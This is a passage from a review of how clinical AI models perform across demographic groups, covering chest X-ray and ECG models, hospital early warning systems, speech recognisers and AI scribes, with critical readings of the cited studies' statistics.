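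The hypothesis was also tested on foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt. In two such models for radiology, each trained on more than a million images, the lists of numbers that represent the images differed most by how the X-ray was taken and less by age, ethnicity and sex. As predicted, balancing the fine-tuning data by sex or race had little effect, while balancing it by view or procedure raised the groups' accuracy by two to three percentage points. Alloula and colleagues suggest that developers measure how much the groups' lists differ before deciding whose data to collect.

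The result for race depends on a coarse "non-White" group that combines Black, Asian, Hispanic and other patients. This group made up about a third of the X-ray data. If Asian patients were a tenth of the group and gained four points from a larger share of the training data, that would raise the group's average by only 0.4 points. Alloula and colleagues warn against concluding that the mix of ethnic groups is irrelevant, and against using their findings to avoid investing in data on marginalised groups.

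### Heart disease and diabetes in a Dutch cohort

Vethman, Bouwman and Veenman (2025) applied the same design to medical records in *Can Improved Data Representation Support AI for Health Equity?* They used Lifelines, a study of 167,729 people in the north of the Netherlands, to predict who would develop diabetes or cardiovascular disease between their first visit and a follow-up years later. They varied each group's share from 0% to 100% while holding sample size and prevalence fixed, and repeated the analysis 20 times.

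For cardiovascular disease, the AUROC for people over 50 rose until they made up about half of the training data and then levelled off. For younger people, it stayed steady until the share of people over 50 passed about 60%, and then it fell. A mix with 50% to 60% of people over 50 therefore served both groups about as well as any. Changing the mix by sex or education had little effect on the AUROC. At every mix, it was higher for one sex than the other, and there was a smaller gap between people with and without higher education.

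For diabetes, changing a group's share of the training data had no clear effect on performance. Results were similar for men and women, while AUROC was slightly higher for younger people and people with higher education, whatever the mix.

Vethman and colleagues also let the training set grow, adding data from each age group separately, which is closer to what recruitment does. For diabetes, extra data from either age group helped both. For cardiovascular disease, a flexible model learned about each age group mainly from that group's own data, but with logistic regression, a simpler method, adding younger people made predictions for older people worse. Theory predicts this when a model is too simple to fit two different patterns, and Vethman and colleagues recommend a separate model for older people in that case.

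They could not test ethnicity. Non-Western migrants made up 1.3% of the cohort, compared with 3.2% of the region's population and nearly 15% of the country's.

### Rules for choosing patients

Developers also change the mix unintentionally when they decide which records to use. Haghighathoseini, Wojtusiak and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cohort Selection Criteria*, predicted deaths among US hospital patients with COVID-19, using records from more than 70 institutions. They made six yes-or-no choices, such as whether to accept a diagnosis code without a positive test and whether to drop records with no exact admission time. They trained models on each of the 64 resulting versions of the dataset and tested them on the others.

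The rule about admission times was among the most influential. AUROCs varied widely, especially for smaller groups and flexible models. With one flexible method, they ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 for White patients and from 0.50 to 0.97 for Asian patients. With logistic regression, they ranged from 0.68 to 0.75 for White patients and from 0.71 to 0.81 for Asian patients.

These ranges do not measure the effect of a group's share, because each rule changes the dataset's size, its prevalence and the test patients at once. But they are much wider than most of the effects in the experiments on shares, so two studies of the same disease could reach different conclusions about a group by selecting patients differently. The results show an AUROC of zero for Native Hawaiian and multiracial patients in some models because there were no data to test.

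### Reweighting instead of collecting

If a group's share of the training data affects how well a model works for that group, developers can give more weight to the group's existing records, which is cheaper than recruiting more patients. They can train the model on those records more often (resampling) or count errors on them more heavily (reweighting). *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested such methods on models that predicted death, long stays and readmission from hospital records in three databases, the largest with 212,140 patients.

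One study compared ordinary training on everyone with separate models for each group, training on equal numbers from each group, and methods that focus on whichever group has the worst results. With few exceptions, none of these alternatives improved on ordinary training for any group. In the largest database, balancing by race meant showing the model each Black patient about 14 times as often as each White patient. This made the predicted risks of death more accurate for Black patients but did not generally improve how well the model ranked patients by risk.

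A likely reason is that repeating a record adds no new information. If a model has learned the quirks of 8,189 Black patients, training it on the same records more often will not correct it. Resampling can help when the model has enough data on a group but gives that group's pattern too little weight. Pfohl and colleagues concluded that improving on ordinary training may require more data, or data that reduce the noise in the prediction.

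Other researchers have had better results. Weng and colleagues cite a comparison of methods for reducing bias in chest X-ray models, in which simply balancing the groups was among the best. Zubair, Zheng and colleagues (2025) report improvements on three medical datasets with *MultiFair*, a newer method that tracks each group's AUROC during training and changes the model's updates to bring those scores closer together. None of these methods can make up for a kind of patient missing from the data.

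### Groups and shares still to test

Most of these experiments concern large groups, which may explain the flat results. Women make up 44% of the images in the NIH dataset, and Larrazabal and colleagues found harm when women's share fell to a quarter or less. Black patients account for 5% of the CheXpertPlus test images, which is in the range where Alloula and colleagues found steeper slopes. But the experiments on race either compared White with non-White patients or, like Lotfinia and colleagues' race-balanced encoders, tried one balanced mix instead of a range of shares. Most of the experiments used public datasets from a few hospitals, and none varied the share of disabled people.

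A better test would vary the share of one group, such as Black patients, in small steps from 0% to 20% while keeping the training set's size and disease prevalence fixed. A separate experiment would add patients from the group without removing others. Both would train models from scratch as well as fine-tune existing ones. The test patients should come from a different hospital and have labels checked by doctors, since Weng and colleagues traced one gap to the test data. Measuring a group's AUROC to within 0.02 when it is near 0.8 requires about 700 people from that group who have the disease, though comparing two models on the same patients requires fewer.

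Testing how the training mix affects accuracy for disabled people requires records that show who is disabled. English family doctors keep registers of people with learning disabilities, which made the IDFracture calculator possible. Researchers could use these registers to train a general fracture model on datasets with increasing shares of people with intellectual disabilities, then test each version on other people from the registers. If accuracy did not change as the share rose, recruiting more people with intellectual disabilities into general datasets would do little for fracture prediction, though a separate calculator might still be needed.

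## Tests of clinical models across race and sex

A hospital that buys a model can measure its accuracy for each group of the hospital's own patients, though it usually cannot retrain the model on a different mix of patients. Researchers test published models in the same way. Their results differ on which groups fare worse, and sometimes on whether any group does.

### Missed disease on chest X-rays

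In a widely cited 2021 study, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues found that chest X-ray models underdiagnosed Black patients and people who belonged to several under-served groups at once. Such studies often use the label "no finding", which X-ray datasets attach to images that show no disease. An ill person who wrongly gets this label may go home untreated, so the false positive rate for "no finding" is used to measure underdiagnosis.

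*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared radiologists with CheXzero, a newer kind of model called a foundation model. CheXzero learned by matching the X-rays in MIMIC-CXR with the text of their reports, without disease labels. To look for pneumonia, it calculates whether an image is closer to a sentence stating that the patient has pneumonia or to one stating that the patient does not.

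On 666 CheXpert images, CheXzero's AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.94 for three findings, and it matched or beat three radiologists. But its rate of missed disease varied more by sex, age and race than the radiologists' rate did, especially between Black women and White men.

That comparison is based on few patients. About 5% of all CheXpert images come from Black patients, so the 666 images probably include about 36 from Black patients and 15 from Black women, and only images that show the disease count towards the rate of missed cases. The paper reports p-values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, which are too small to come from so few patients. They probably come from comparing 1,000 random resamples of the same images, and taking more resamples would make them smaller without adding evidence.

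On 357,167 images from MIMIC-CXR, CheXzero missed disease more often in women, in Black patients and in people aged 18 to 40, and more often still in Black women. The rate of missed disease was about 20 percentage points higher in women aged 18 to 40 than in women over 80. Many of these images were in CheXzero's training data, but Yang and colleagues found consistent gaps in data from Stanford, NIH and Vietnam.

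The groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms, as in Lotfinia and colleagues' models, so a different threshold might remove part of the gap. Younger patients are also less likely to be ill, so a model that can estimate age from an image may score them lower.

Yang and colleagues also tested CheXzero on 48 findings in PadChest, the Spanish dataset. For 31 of them, the share of cases the model missed differed between women and men by more than five percentage points. The largest difference, 24 points, was for multiple nodules, which appeared in 102 images. With about 50 images from each sex, chance alone would produce a gap larger than five points more than half the time. For breathing tubes in the neck, the gap between the youngest and oldest adults was 100 points. The model caught every tube in one age group and none in the other, which suggests that at least one group had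 very few images.

A model's gaps between groups also depend on where researchers test it. Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero with a model trained on disease labels. The two had almost the same overall AUROC for "no finding", but CheXzero had smaller gaps on the MIMIC-CXR test images, while the other model generally had smaller gaps on the other four datasets. A hospital therefore cannot assume that the model that was fairer in a published test will also be fairer for its own patients.

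### Accuracy and group size

*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* tested whether a group's share of the data determines accuracy, which would make models do worst for the smallest groups. It used the same type of model on three datasets, training and testing within each one. The AUROCs are averages over five diseases and "no finding".

| Dataset | Women's share | AUROC, women | AUROC, men |
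|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 34.4% | 0.798 | 0.853 |
| NIH | 45.4% | 0.901 | 0.933 |
| PadChest | 52.9% | 0.913 | 0.958 |

The gap was widest in CheXpert, which had the smallest share of women, but results were also worse for women in PadChest, where they were the majority. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that accuracy closely follows each group's share, as do its results for age. In PadChest, the AUROC was 0.824 for people over 65, who made up 62.6% of patients, and 0.966 for those aged 40 to 64, who made up 31.1%.

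The paper gives no confidence intervals, and some of the averages depend on very few images. The PadChest data included 48 images showing a collapsed lung, so the tenth set aside for testing had about five, yet the condition counts for a sixth of the average.

In CheXpert, the model missed a slightly smaller share of disease in women than in men (sensitivity 78% versus 75%), but it gave women more false alarms (specificity 57% versus 80%). This gap is not inevitable with Stanford images. The enlarged-heart model in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained on about 16 times as many images from the same hospital, had an AUROC of 0.85 for women and 0.86 for men.

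The largest group in a dataset does not always get the best results. *FairLLaVA* (Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) compared models that write the findings section of an X-ray report. It scored each report by its overlap in wording with the radiologist's version and by GREEN, a measure that uses a language model to count clinically significant errors. On MIMIC-CXR, the reports for Black patients almost always scored best, although the data included fewer than half as many Black patients as White patients. Reports for White patients, the largest group, did not score best with any of the existing models. In PadChest, people over 65 were the largest age group, and their reports never scored best.

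Training on equal numbers from each group increased the gap in GREEN score between the highest- and lowest-scoring racial groups to 15.3 points, compared with 8.0 points for a similar model without this balancing. This may be because balancing gives more weight to smaller groups, one of which already had the best scores. Both gaps are imprecise, because each is the difference between the highest and lowest of several scores, and the test data included only 77 Asian and 51 Hispanic patients.

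CheXzero, however, missed disease more often in Black patients from the same hospital. Both results can be true because Bhosale and colleagues measured how closely a report resembles a radiologist's, while Yang and colleagues measured how often a model labels an ill person healthy at one threshold. A model could write reports for Black patients that match radiologists' reports well on average and still miss disease in them more often.

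### Skin images by skin tone

There are fewer results for skin images, because few datasets record skin tone and few studies report accuracy by skin type. *Race, Sex and Age Disparities in the Performance of ECG Deep Learning* (Kaur, Hughes and colleagues, 2023) cites two such results. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues found in 2022 that dermatology models had significantly lower AUROCs on a deliberately diverse set of images. Kamulegeya and colleagues tested a system in Uganda in 2019 and found that its diagnostic accuracy was 50% lower for darker-skinned patients. Barbosa da Silva and colleagues give a similar figure, which may come from the same test.

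A fall that large is alarming, but skin tone may not be the only cause. The cameras, lighting and mix of skin conditions in Ugandan clinics probably differ from those in the system's training data. A cleaner comparison would use photographs of the same conditions on light and dark skin from the same clinics, with a biopsy to confirm each diagnosis where possible. It would also need a skin tone label for each patient, since skin tone varies widely within every racial group.

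### Heart tracings

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical signals through electrodes on the skin. Kaur and colleagues trained a model on ECGs from Stanford's hospital to predict who would develop heart failure within five years, and tested it on 160,312 ECGs. With all ages combined, its AUROC was nearly the same for every racial group, but this was not true among patients aged 40 or under.

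| | AUROC, all ages | AUROC, aged 0–40 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Hispanic | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Asian | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Black | 0.78 | 0.69 |

The confidence interval for young Black patients, 0.64 to 0.75, does not overlap with the interval for any other group of that age. The difference was clearest among women. It does not show in the figures for all ages because most people who develop heart failure are older. Heart failure was also more common than the model predicted among Black patients overall, especially Black women.

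Kaur and colleagues suggest that the model misclassified normal variation as disease. Healthy young Black women often have ECG patterns that doctors would consider signs of disease in White patients. Of the patients, 4.0% were Black and 56.5% were White. If this explanation is right, more ECGs from young Black women should reduce these errors.

Kaur and colleagues tried training on equal numbers of patients from each racial group and training a separate model for each group. Neither raised the AUROC for young Black patients. But both approaches used much less data than the original model, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the training data's racial makeup from that of the smaller sample. Giving the model each patient's race, age and sex narrowed the gap, partly because predictions got worse for the other groups.

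A lower threshold helped more. The best single threshold for all patients was a predicted risk of 20%. Lowering it to 15% for young Black women raised the share of future heart failure cases caught in that group by 21 percentage points. The share of flagged women who developed heart failure also rose slightly. A lower threshold usually reduces that share, so small numbers may have affected the result. The researchers appear to have chosen the thresholds and measured the benefit on the same patients, which would make the gain look larger than it would be for new patients.

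Other ECG models have worked about equally well across groups. The review *Artificial Intelligence and ECG* describes how Noseworthy and colleagues tested a model that detects weakly pumping hearts. In almost 100,000 patients, the AUROC was high for White, Black, Asian, Hispanic and Native American people, even though the model was trained on a homogeneous population. Hsieh, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about a model trained on demographically unbalanced data, in *Artificial intelligence electrocardiography for left ventricular systolic dysfunction demonstrates preserved performance*. Several of these researchers work for the company Carelog. Signs of a heart that already pumps weakly may be more alike across groups than the early signs of a disease that develops years later.

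Tests on small groups can be inconclusive. *Postdevelopment Performance and Validation of the Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Electrocardiogram* evaluates a model that detects amyloidosis, a build-up of abnormal protein in the heart. The model's AUROC was at least 0.81 for Black and White patients and 0.66 for Hispanic patients. The confidence interval for Hispanic patients ran from 0.42 to 0.90, so the model could be worse than guessing for them or better than it is for the other groups.

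Some published gaps do not measure accuracy. *Artificial intelligence bias in the prediction and detection of cardiovascular disease* reviews a model that detects heart valve disease, tested on 77,163 patients. The model performed worse for older patients, with an AUROC of 0.73 for those over 80 and 0.81 for adults up to 60. The review also describes the model as doing worse for Black patients because the prevalence detected was 4.4% among them and 10% among White patients. A perfect model would have produced the same figures if those were the true rates of valve disease in the two groups.

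Heart models that use X-rays can also perform similarly across groups. *Deep learning to detect left ventricular structural abnormalities in chest X-rays* found no significant difference in performance between Black and White patients or between Hispanic and non-Hispanic patients, even though Black and Hispanic adults have a higher risk of heart failure. Results were also similar for men and women.

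### Early warning systems on hospital wards

Most of these models came from research projects, but early warning systems are already used in routine care. They use data such as vital signs and blood tests to estimate which patients on a ward will soon die or need intensive care.

Hundreds of hospitals have adopted the Deterioration Index, which the medical records company Epic released in 2017. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model* (Byrd, 2023) tested it in eight hospitals in the American Midwest because Epic does not report how well it works by race, ethnicity, age or sex. Overall, the index predicted deterioration modestly well. Measures of bias were 14% worse for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, and 19% worse for patients who chose not to disclose their ethnicity.

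The figure for patients who declined to give their race is hard to explain by ancestry, since people of any background can decline. These patients may differ from others in how ill they are, how they arrived at the hospital or how much staff wrote in their records. The same differences might account for some of the gap for American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

CHARTwatch, a system on the general medicine wards of a large academic hospital, performed more evenly across patient groups. Colacci, Pou-Prom and colleagues (2025) compared a period before its introduction with the period of its use, from late 2020 to mid-2022. The system's sensitivity was similar by age, sex, homelessness and type of neighbourhood. Specificity was lower for the oldest patients, so they had more false alarms.

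The test had no reliable data on patients' race, so it used the share of residents in each neighbourhood who were racialised or newcomers. This can understate gaps between racial groups. Suppose the system catches 70% of deteriorating White patients and 60% of others. If White people are 80% of the deteriorating patients from one type of neighbourhood and 50% of those from the other, sensitivity will be 68% in the first and 65% in the second, a gap of three points instead of 10.

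Colacci and colleagues also found that deaths among patients not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6% after the hospital introduced CHARTwatch. The change was not statistically significant in any single subgroup. The study compared two periods, so it cannot rule out that other changes in care caused the drop.

The share of homeless patients with new instructions about resuscitation rose from 2.7% to 27.5%, with no significant change for other patients. This may mean that staff began having conversations they had previously missed. The figures do not show whether homeless patients' decisions reflected their wishes, or whether staff steered them towards refusing treatment.

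These systems are still rarely tested by group. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* notes that most early warning scores in use had not been tested in important subgroups. Its own score was developed on 901,491 hospital admissions and first tested on 1,769,461, which should be enough data for many groups.

### A review of American studies

In *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*, Ojukwu, Mamah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 27 US studies of medical imaging, which they found by searching five databases. They concluded that several of the studies had found lower sensitivity or more underdiagnosis in minority groups, particularly Black and Hispanic patients, and called for more diverse training data.

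Only five or six of the 27 studies in the review appear to measure a model's performance separately by race. They cover chest X-rays, glaucoma, breast ultrasound, the prediction of deaths and COVID-19, though the review does not specify the subgroups in the COVID-19 study. Two of these studies report no racial bias in their titles. Many of the others cover different subjects, such as how often Black patients receive scans, how hospitals govern AI and what regulators publish. The review also includes the experiment by Larrazabal and colleagues, which varied sex but not race.

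The review's stated rules would have excluded several of its own studies. It ruled out research on children alone and AI that does not use images, but included a study of children's waiting times in emergency departments and another on predicting sepsis. It gives no accuracy figures for any racial group because, according to Ojukwu and colleagues, the studies were too varied and too sparsely reported to combine. The review is therefore a guide to a handful of relevant papers, not a set of 27 findings of racial bias.

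### Groups that the usual categories miss

Testing combinations of race, sex and age can reveal gaps like the one for young Black women, but the groups become small. Two sexes, four racial groups and four age bands make 32 combinations. In the amyloidosis test, there was one case among men under 30 and one among men in their thirties. Colacci and colleagues did not test combinations because too few patients had died or moved to intensive care. With 32 groups, a model will also seem to perform poorly for a few by chance, so a gap in one group needs checking on new patients.

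A model may also fail for people who share something that nobody recorded. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* searched for such groups among 22,281 chest X-rays. The researchers used a general-purpose image model to describe each image numerically. They combined these descriptions with their own model's predictions of enlarged hearts, then used software to sort similar cases into 15 groups.

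| | 17 groups from recorded data | 15 groups found by software |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.39 to 0.60 | 0.10 to 0.98 |
| AUROC | 0.82 to 0.91 | 0.67 to 0.89 |

The recorded data included sex, race, age, body weight, the angle of the X-ray and other illnesses. The software's groups had much wider gaps. The researchers then checked what the members of each group had in common and found the strongest links with how staff had taken the image and with medical devices such as pacemakers. Pacific Islander was the only racial or ethnic category significantly linked to any group, and sex had a mild influence on five groups.

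Part of the difference comes from the method. The software sorts images partly by the model's own predictions, so it can group together images that the model scored highly. The model will flag nearly everyone in such a group, so sensitivity will automatically be high and specificity low. The group with the lowest AUROC was like this, with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 2%.

The results for other groups are harder to dismiss. In a group consisting largely of heavy men, the model found only about 10% of enlarged hearts, although the margin of error was also ten points. Two other groups had many images with medical devices, but the model's sensitivity was 39% in one and 15% in the other. None of the recorded data explained the difference, so someone would have to look at the images to find the cause. In a small trial, the researchers also used the discovered groups to reduce the model's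 bias.

### Other explanations for a gap

Testing a finished model can show that it performs better for some groups than others, but not why, because groups also differ in ways unrelated to their share of the training data.

One reason a model's sensitivity can differ between groups is how staff take the images. In the enlarged-heart test, sensitivity was 59% for X-rays taken from back to front, usually with the patient standing, and 46% for those taken from front to back, often in bed. If 60% of the patients with enlarged hearts in one group had back-to-front X-rays and only 10% of those in another did, the model's sensitivity would be 54% for the first group and 47% for the second, even though its sensitivity for each kind of X-ray was the same in both groups.

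Age can have the same effect. In Kaur and colleagues' data, the AUROC for predicting heart failure fell from 0.80 in the youngest patients to 0.66 in those over 80, even though the training data contained more older people. A group with more elderly members would therefore have a lower AUROC overall. To check for such effects, Bhosale and colleagues compared racial groups only within the same age band and sex. For one existing model, this reduced the racial gap from 6.2 to 3.6 points on a measure of clinical facts, and from 8.0 to 6.3 in GREEN score. Differences in age and sex may therefore explain some of the racial gap, but probably not all of it.

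Disease severity is harder to check because few datasets record it. If people in one group reach hospital later, their disease will be more advanced and easier to see, and the model will appear more sensitive for them. This could be why the enlarged-heart model had its highest sensitivity for Black patients. Prevalence also varies between groups. Heart failure developed in 23.3% of Black patients and 18.3% of White patients in the Stanford ECG data, and Yang and colleagues found significant differences in MIMIC-CXR.

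A model's accuracy can depend more on the hospital than on the patient's race or sex. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* tested models on X-rays from hospitals other than the one that supplied the training data. One model had an AUROC of 0.88 on the Boston images it was built for and 0.50, no better than guessing, on Stanford's. That drop is many times larger than the gap between men and women in any of the datasets. It is not inevitable, since CheXzero also learned from Boston images and had AUROCs above 0.9 on Stanford's. But where it happens, it could look like a racial gap in pooled data like Lotfinia and colleagues', in which most of the Black patients came from one hospital.

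Researchers can reduce these problems by comparing patients of the same age, from the same hospital, with the same type of scan. Any remaining gap could come from faulty labels, unrecorded differences in illness or the group's small share of the training data.

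## Speech recognition and voice diagnosis across groups

Transcription is easier to test than diagnosis because anyone can check a transcript against the recording, whereas a test of an X-ray model depends on labels that may be wrong. Researchers have compared speech software across races, accents and speech impairments, but often with very few speakers.

### Two uses of speech in health care

*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* describes how an AI scribe records a visit and drafts the clinician's notes. Speech recognition software converts the sound into a transcript, and other software works out who was speaking. A language model then turns the transcript into a draft note for the clinician to correct and sign. Mistakes at one step carry over to the next, so if the software attributes a doctor's question to the patient, the note may list a symptom the patient never mentioned.

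Researchers usually score transcripts by word error rate. *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which software adds "actually", writes "coffee" for "cough" and "just" for "chest", and drops "this" and "um". Those five errors in a 20-word sentence would be a rate of 25%.

Voice diagnosis models predict illness from features of speech such as pitch, loudness and pauses, and sometimes from word choice. *Responsible development of clinical speech AI* (Berisha and Liss, 2024) ranks conditions by how directly they affect speech. A cleft palate changes the sound itself. Parkinson's disease disturbs control of the speech muscles, and Alzheimer's disease makes words harder to find. Depression affects speech least directly, through mood and thought, so its signs vary more from person to person and are harder for a model to learn.

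### Who is in the speech collections

Clinical speech collections are much smaller than those used to train general speech recognisers. OpenAI's Whisper learned from 680,000 hours of speech in many languages, according to Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally*. Berisha and Liss cite an analysis of clinical speech in which the largest samples had tens to hundreds of minutes.

The number of hours of recorded speech in a dataset does not show who was speaking. Zolnoori and colleagues attribute speech recognisers' errors with Black speakers mainly to training data, and mention a collection from Texas Instruments and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 4% of speakers are Black. That collection is far smaller than the data used to train a modern recogniser, so it is weak evidence about current products.

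*Using voice and speech data in healthcare* (Malo, Bouhouita-Guermech and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 65 papers and found that men and adults with typical speech are over-represented in health voice collections. *HUPA*, which presents a set of Spanish voice recordings, also surveys older collections of disordered voices. Most speakers in these older collections are adults, and the mix of sexes often reflects which patients a clinic treated. The most reused collections are in English, but others are in German, Italian, Arabic and Mandarin.

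The collections behind the tests of dysarthria, home nursing and voice diagnosis are small:

| Recordings | Speakers | Make-up |
|---|---|---|
| TORGO, impaired speech | 15 | 8 with dysarthria (5 men, 3 women), 7 without |
| Home nursing visits in New York | 47 | 19 White, 16 Black, 12 of other races |
| VerBIO, public speaking (native English speakers only) | 30 | 15 White, 9 Hispanic, 6 African American; 16 men, 14 women |
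| DAIC-WoZ, interviews about distress | 107 | 63 men, 44 women |

The home nursing recordings left out some of the patients whose speech is hardest to transcribe, because patients had to speak English well, talk to the nurse without a carer's help and understand the consent form. Most general speech collections also lack people with impaired speech, and the Speech Accessibility Project is trying to fill that gap by recording them.

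### Errors by race and accent

In the best-known comparison by race, from 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues found that major commercial automatic speech recognition (ASR) systems made nearly twice as many errors for African American speakers as for white speakers (cited in *ASR Under the Stethoscope*, 2025). In 2017, another researcher had found differences between men and women in YouTube's automatic captions.

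Gaps by race have since appeared in other recordings. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) tested four companies' recognisers on people from the Pacific Northwest of the United States, including members of the Yakama, a Native American people. These are the word error rates:

| Company | White | African American | Mexican American | Yakama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
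| Amazon | 7% | 9% | 13% | 12% |
| Apple | 14% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 16% | 26% | 21% | 23% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |
| Average | 15% | 20% | 23% | 21% |

No group had a lower error rate than White speakers with any recogniser, but the choice of product mattered at least as much as race. Amazon's recogniser made fewer errors for every group than the other companies' products made for White speakers. For Mexican American speakers, switching from IBM's recogniser to Amazon's would cut the error rate by 22 percentage points, while lowering IBM's rate to the one it had for White speakers would cut it by 14. Amazon's error rate for Mexican Americans was still nearly double its rate for White speakers.

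Zolnoori and colleagues tested speech recognisers on recordings of home nursing visits, in which older patients talked to nurses about their health. The abstract describes 35 Black and White patients, but the accuracy figures come from only ten of them, five from each group, because the team made careful manual transcripts only for those ten. The table shows the median word error rate over 860 utterances (separate things a patient said).

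| Recogniser | White patients | Black patients | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, general version | 33% | 50% | 0.016 |
| Amazon, medical version | 37% | 54% | 0.0012 |
| Whisper | 72% | 75% | 0.66 |

The study appears to have calculated its p-values as if every utterance were independent. Utterances from one patient share a voice, a room and a microphone, so these 860 utterances provide much less evidence than 860 independent ones would. With five people in each group, one or two who were hard to transcribe could account for most of the gap.

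Dialect is still a plausible cause. Many Black Americans speak African American Vernacular English, in which "th" can sound like "d" and speakers may leave out "is" or "are". A recogniser trained on few such speakers is more likely to pick the wrong word. Utterance length is a less likely cause, because Black and White patients both averaged about 13 words per utterance. Amazon's general version did make more errors on short utterances, with an average error rate of 86% on those of fewer than five words and 37% on those of more than 11, partly because the software often assigned short replies to the wrong speaker.

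Later reviews rely heavily on these ten patients. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* cites them as its evidence on race. *Beyond Time Saved* does too, and wrongly reports that every recogniser did significantly worse for Black patients. The larger tests outside medicine are better evidence of a racial gap.

Speech recognisers also make more errors with unfamiliar accents. *ASR Under the Stethoscope* cites a clinical study in which recognisers did worse for people born outside Germany. In *Accents Still Confuse AI*, Whisper and a variant of it made significantly more errors on clinical texts spoken by non-native English speakers. The researchers then had a language model, GPT-4o, correct the transcripts, which recovered the lost accuracy. A language model can do this by replacing words that don't fit the context, such as "coffee" in a sentence about chest pain.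 But it could also replace something unusual that a patient really said with something more likely, and such mistakes would barely change the average error rate.

People who switch languages mid-conversation face a similar problem. *Voice Agents* (2026), a review, describes recognisers that got many critical words wrong in clinical speech of this kind, even though their overall accuracy looked acceptable.

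### Scribes in simulated visits

Accent made less difference in a test of a complete scribe. In *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries*, actors played patients with five personality types in four scenarios. The researchers also recorded versions of five consultation scripts in seven accents, for the doctor and for the patient, mostly with synthetic voices. One commercial scribe summarized each version.

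Neither personality nor accent significantly changed the number of errors (p = 0.85 for patients' accents and 0.98 for doctors'). Most errors were omissions, and the scribe left out slightly more when the doctor had a Chinese or Indian accent. It rarely invented details or made factual mistakes.

This is compatible with the tests of recognisers. A summary keeps only the main points of a conversation, so the scribe can misrecognise many words without harming the summary. The test also used synthetic voices chosen to be intelligible, with no background noise or interruptions. With five scenarios for each accent, it could have missed a modest difference.

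The scribe's accuracy varied widely with the type of speech impairment. The researchers played it public recordings of people with five kinds of impairment and checked its transcripts against what the speakers had said. Recognition was nearly perfect for people with a cleft palate or a vowel disorder. It was much worse for people with phonological impairment, who replace some speech sounds with others in a regular pattern, and articulation disorders also caused many errors. The recordings were not medical conversations, so the scribe wrote no summaries. Several of these impairments are mainly childhood conditions, so the results may not apply to an adult whose speech changed after a stroke.

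The US Veterans Health Administration ran a broader test with 11 AI scribes. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), the scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing which were human. The human notes scored higher in all five cases. The biggest difference was in a back pain case, where the human notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes averaged 20.3.

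Two of the visits had accented speech, one had background noise and one had speech through masks. The Hospitalist reports wider gaps for the noisy and masked visits. The clinicians worked from the same recordings, so noise and masks probably affected the scribes more than people. But each condition appeared in a different medical case, so a harder case could also have widened the gap. A cleaner test would record the same visit with and without a mask.

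The AI scribes scored worst on thoroughness, with a deficit of 1.23 points on a five-point scale (HealthDay, 2026). Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) tested seven products on eight scenarios in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* and also found that omissions were the main kind of error. The nursing researcher Maxim Topaz told The Hospitalist that omissions are harder to catch than invented details because the rest of the note still reads well.

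Patients who need an interpreter face another source of error, because AI scribes can copy the interpreter's mistakes into the visit notes. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026), medical students acted out visits between an English-speaking clinician and a Spanish-speaking patient. The scripts contained 20 deliberate interpreter mistakes, ten in translating the patient's words and ten in translating the clinician's. One scribe copied 11 mistakes into its notes, eight from the patient's words and three from the clinician's. The other copied 12, including all ten from the patient's words.

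One scribe sometimes recorded what the patient said in Spanish even when the interpreter left it out, such as that a child was wheezing. In another case, the interpreter did not pass on a question about black stools, a possible sign of bleeding, but both scribes recorded that the patient had denied having them. A false denial like this could lead a doctor to rule out bleeding. The test used few scripts and dates from August 2025.

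Reports from clinics describe similar problems but do not give error rates. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* linked incorrect terms in notes to accents and unclear audio. They also described notes that mixed up speakers, including one that recorded a spouse's transplant history as the patient's. Disabled people who attend with a relative or carer may be more affected by such mix-ups, though nobody appears to have measured this. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, analysed user feedback at a large American hospital system and found that the most important transcription errors concerned medication and treatment. This feedback cannot show how common errors are, because clinicians may correct a note without reporting it.

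### Errors by severity of dysarthria

*Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2026) tested eight commercial services on the eight TORGO speakers with dysarthria. Four were conventional speech recognisers, and four were multimodal language models, which accept sound as well as text and might be able to use context to identify an unclear word. All eight ran with default settings in September 2025. The table shows the average word error rate for six of them.

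| Service | Mild (2 speakers) | Moderate (2 speakers) | Severe (4 speakers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI | 1.7% | 18.2% | 51.8% |
| Whisper | 1.6% | 17.7% | 52.9% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 Medical | 3.1% | 23.8% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 17.9% | 60.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.3% | 22.5% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6% | 31.6% | 68.8% |

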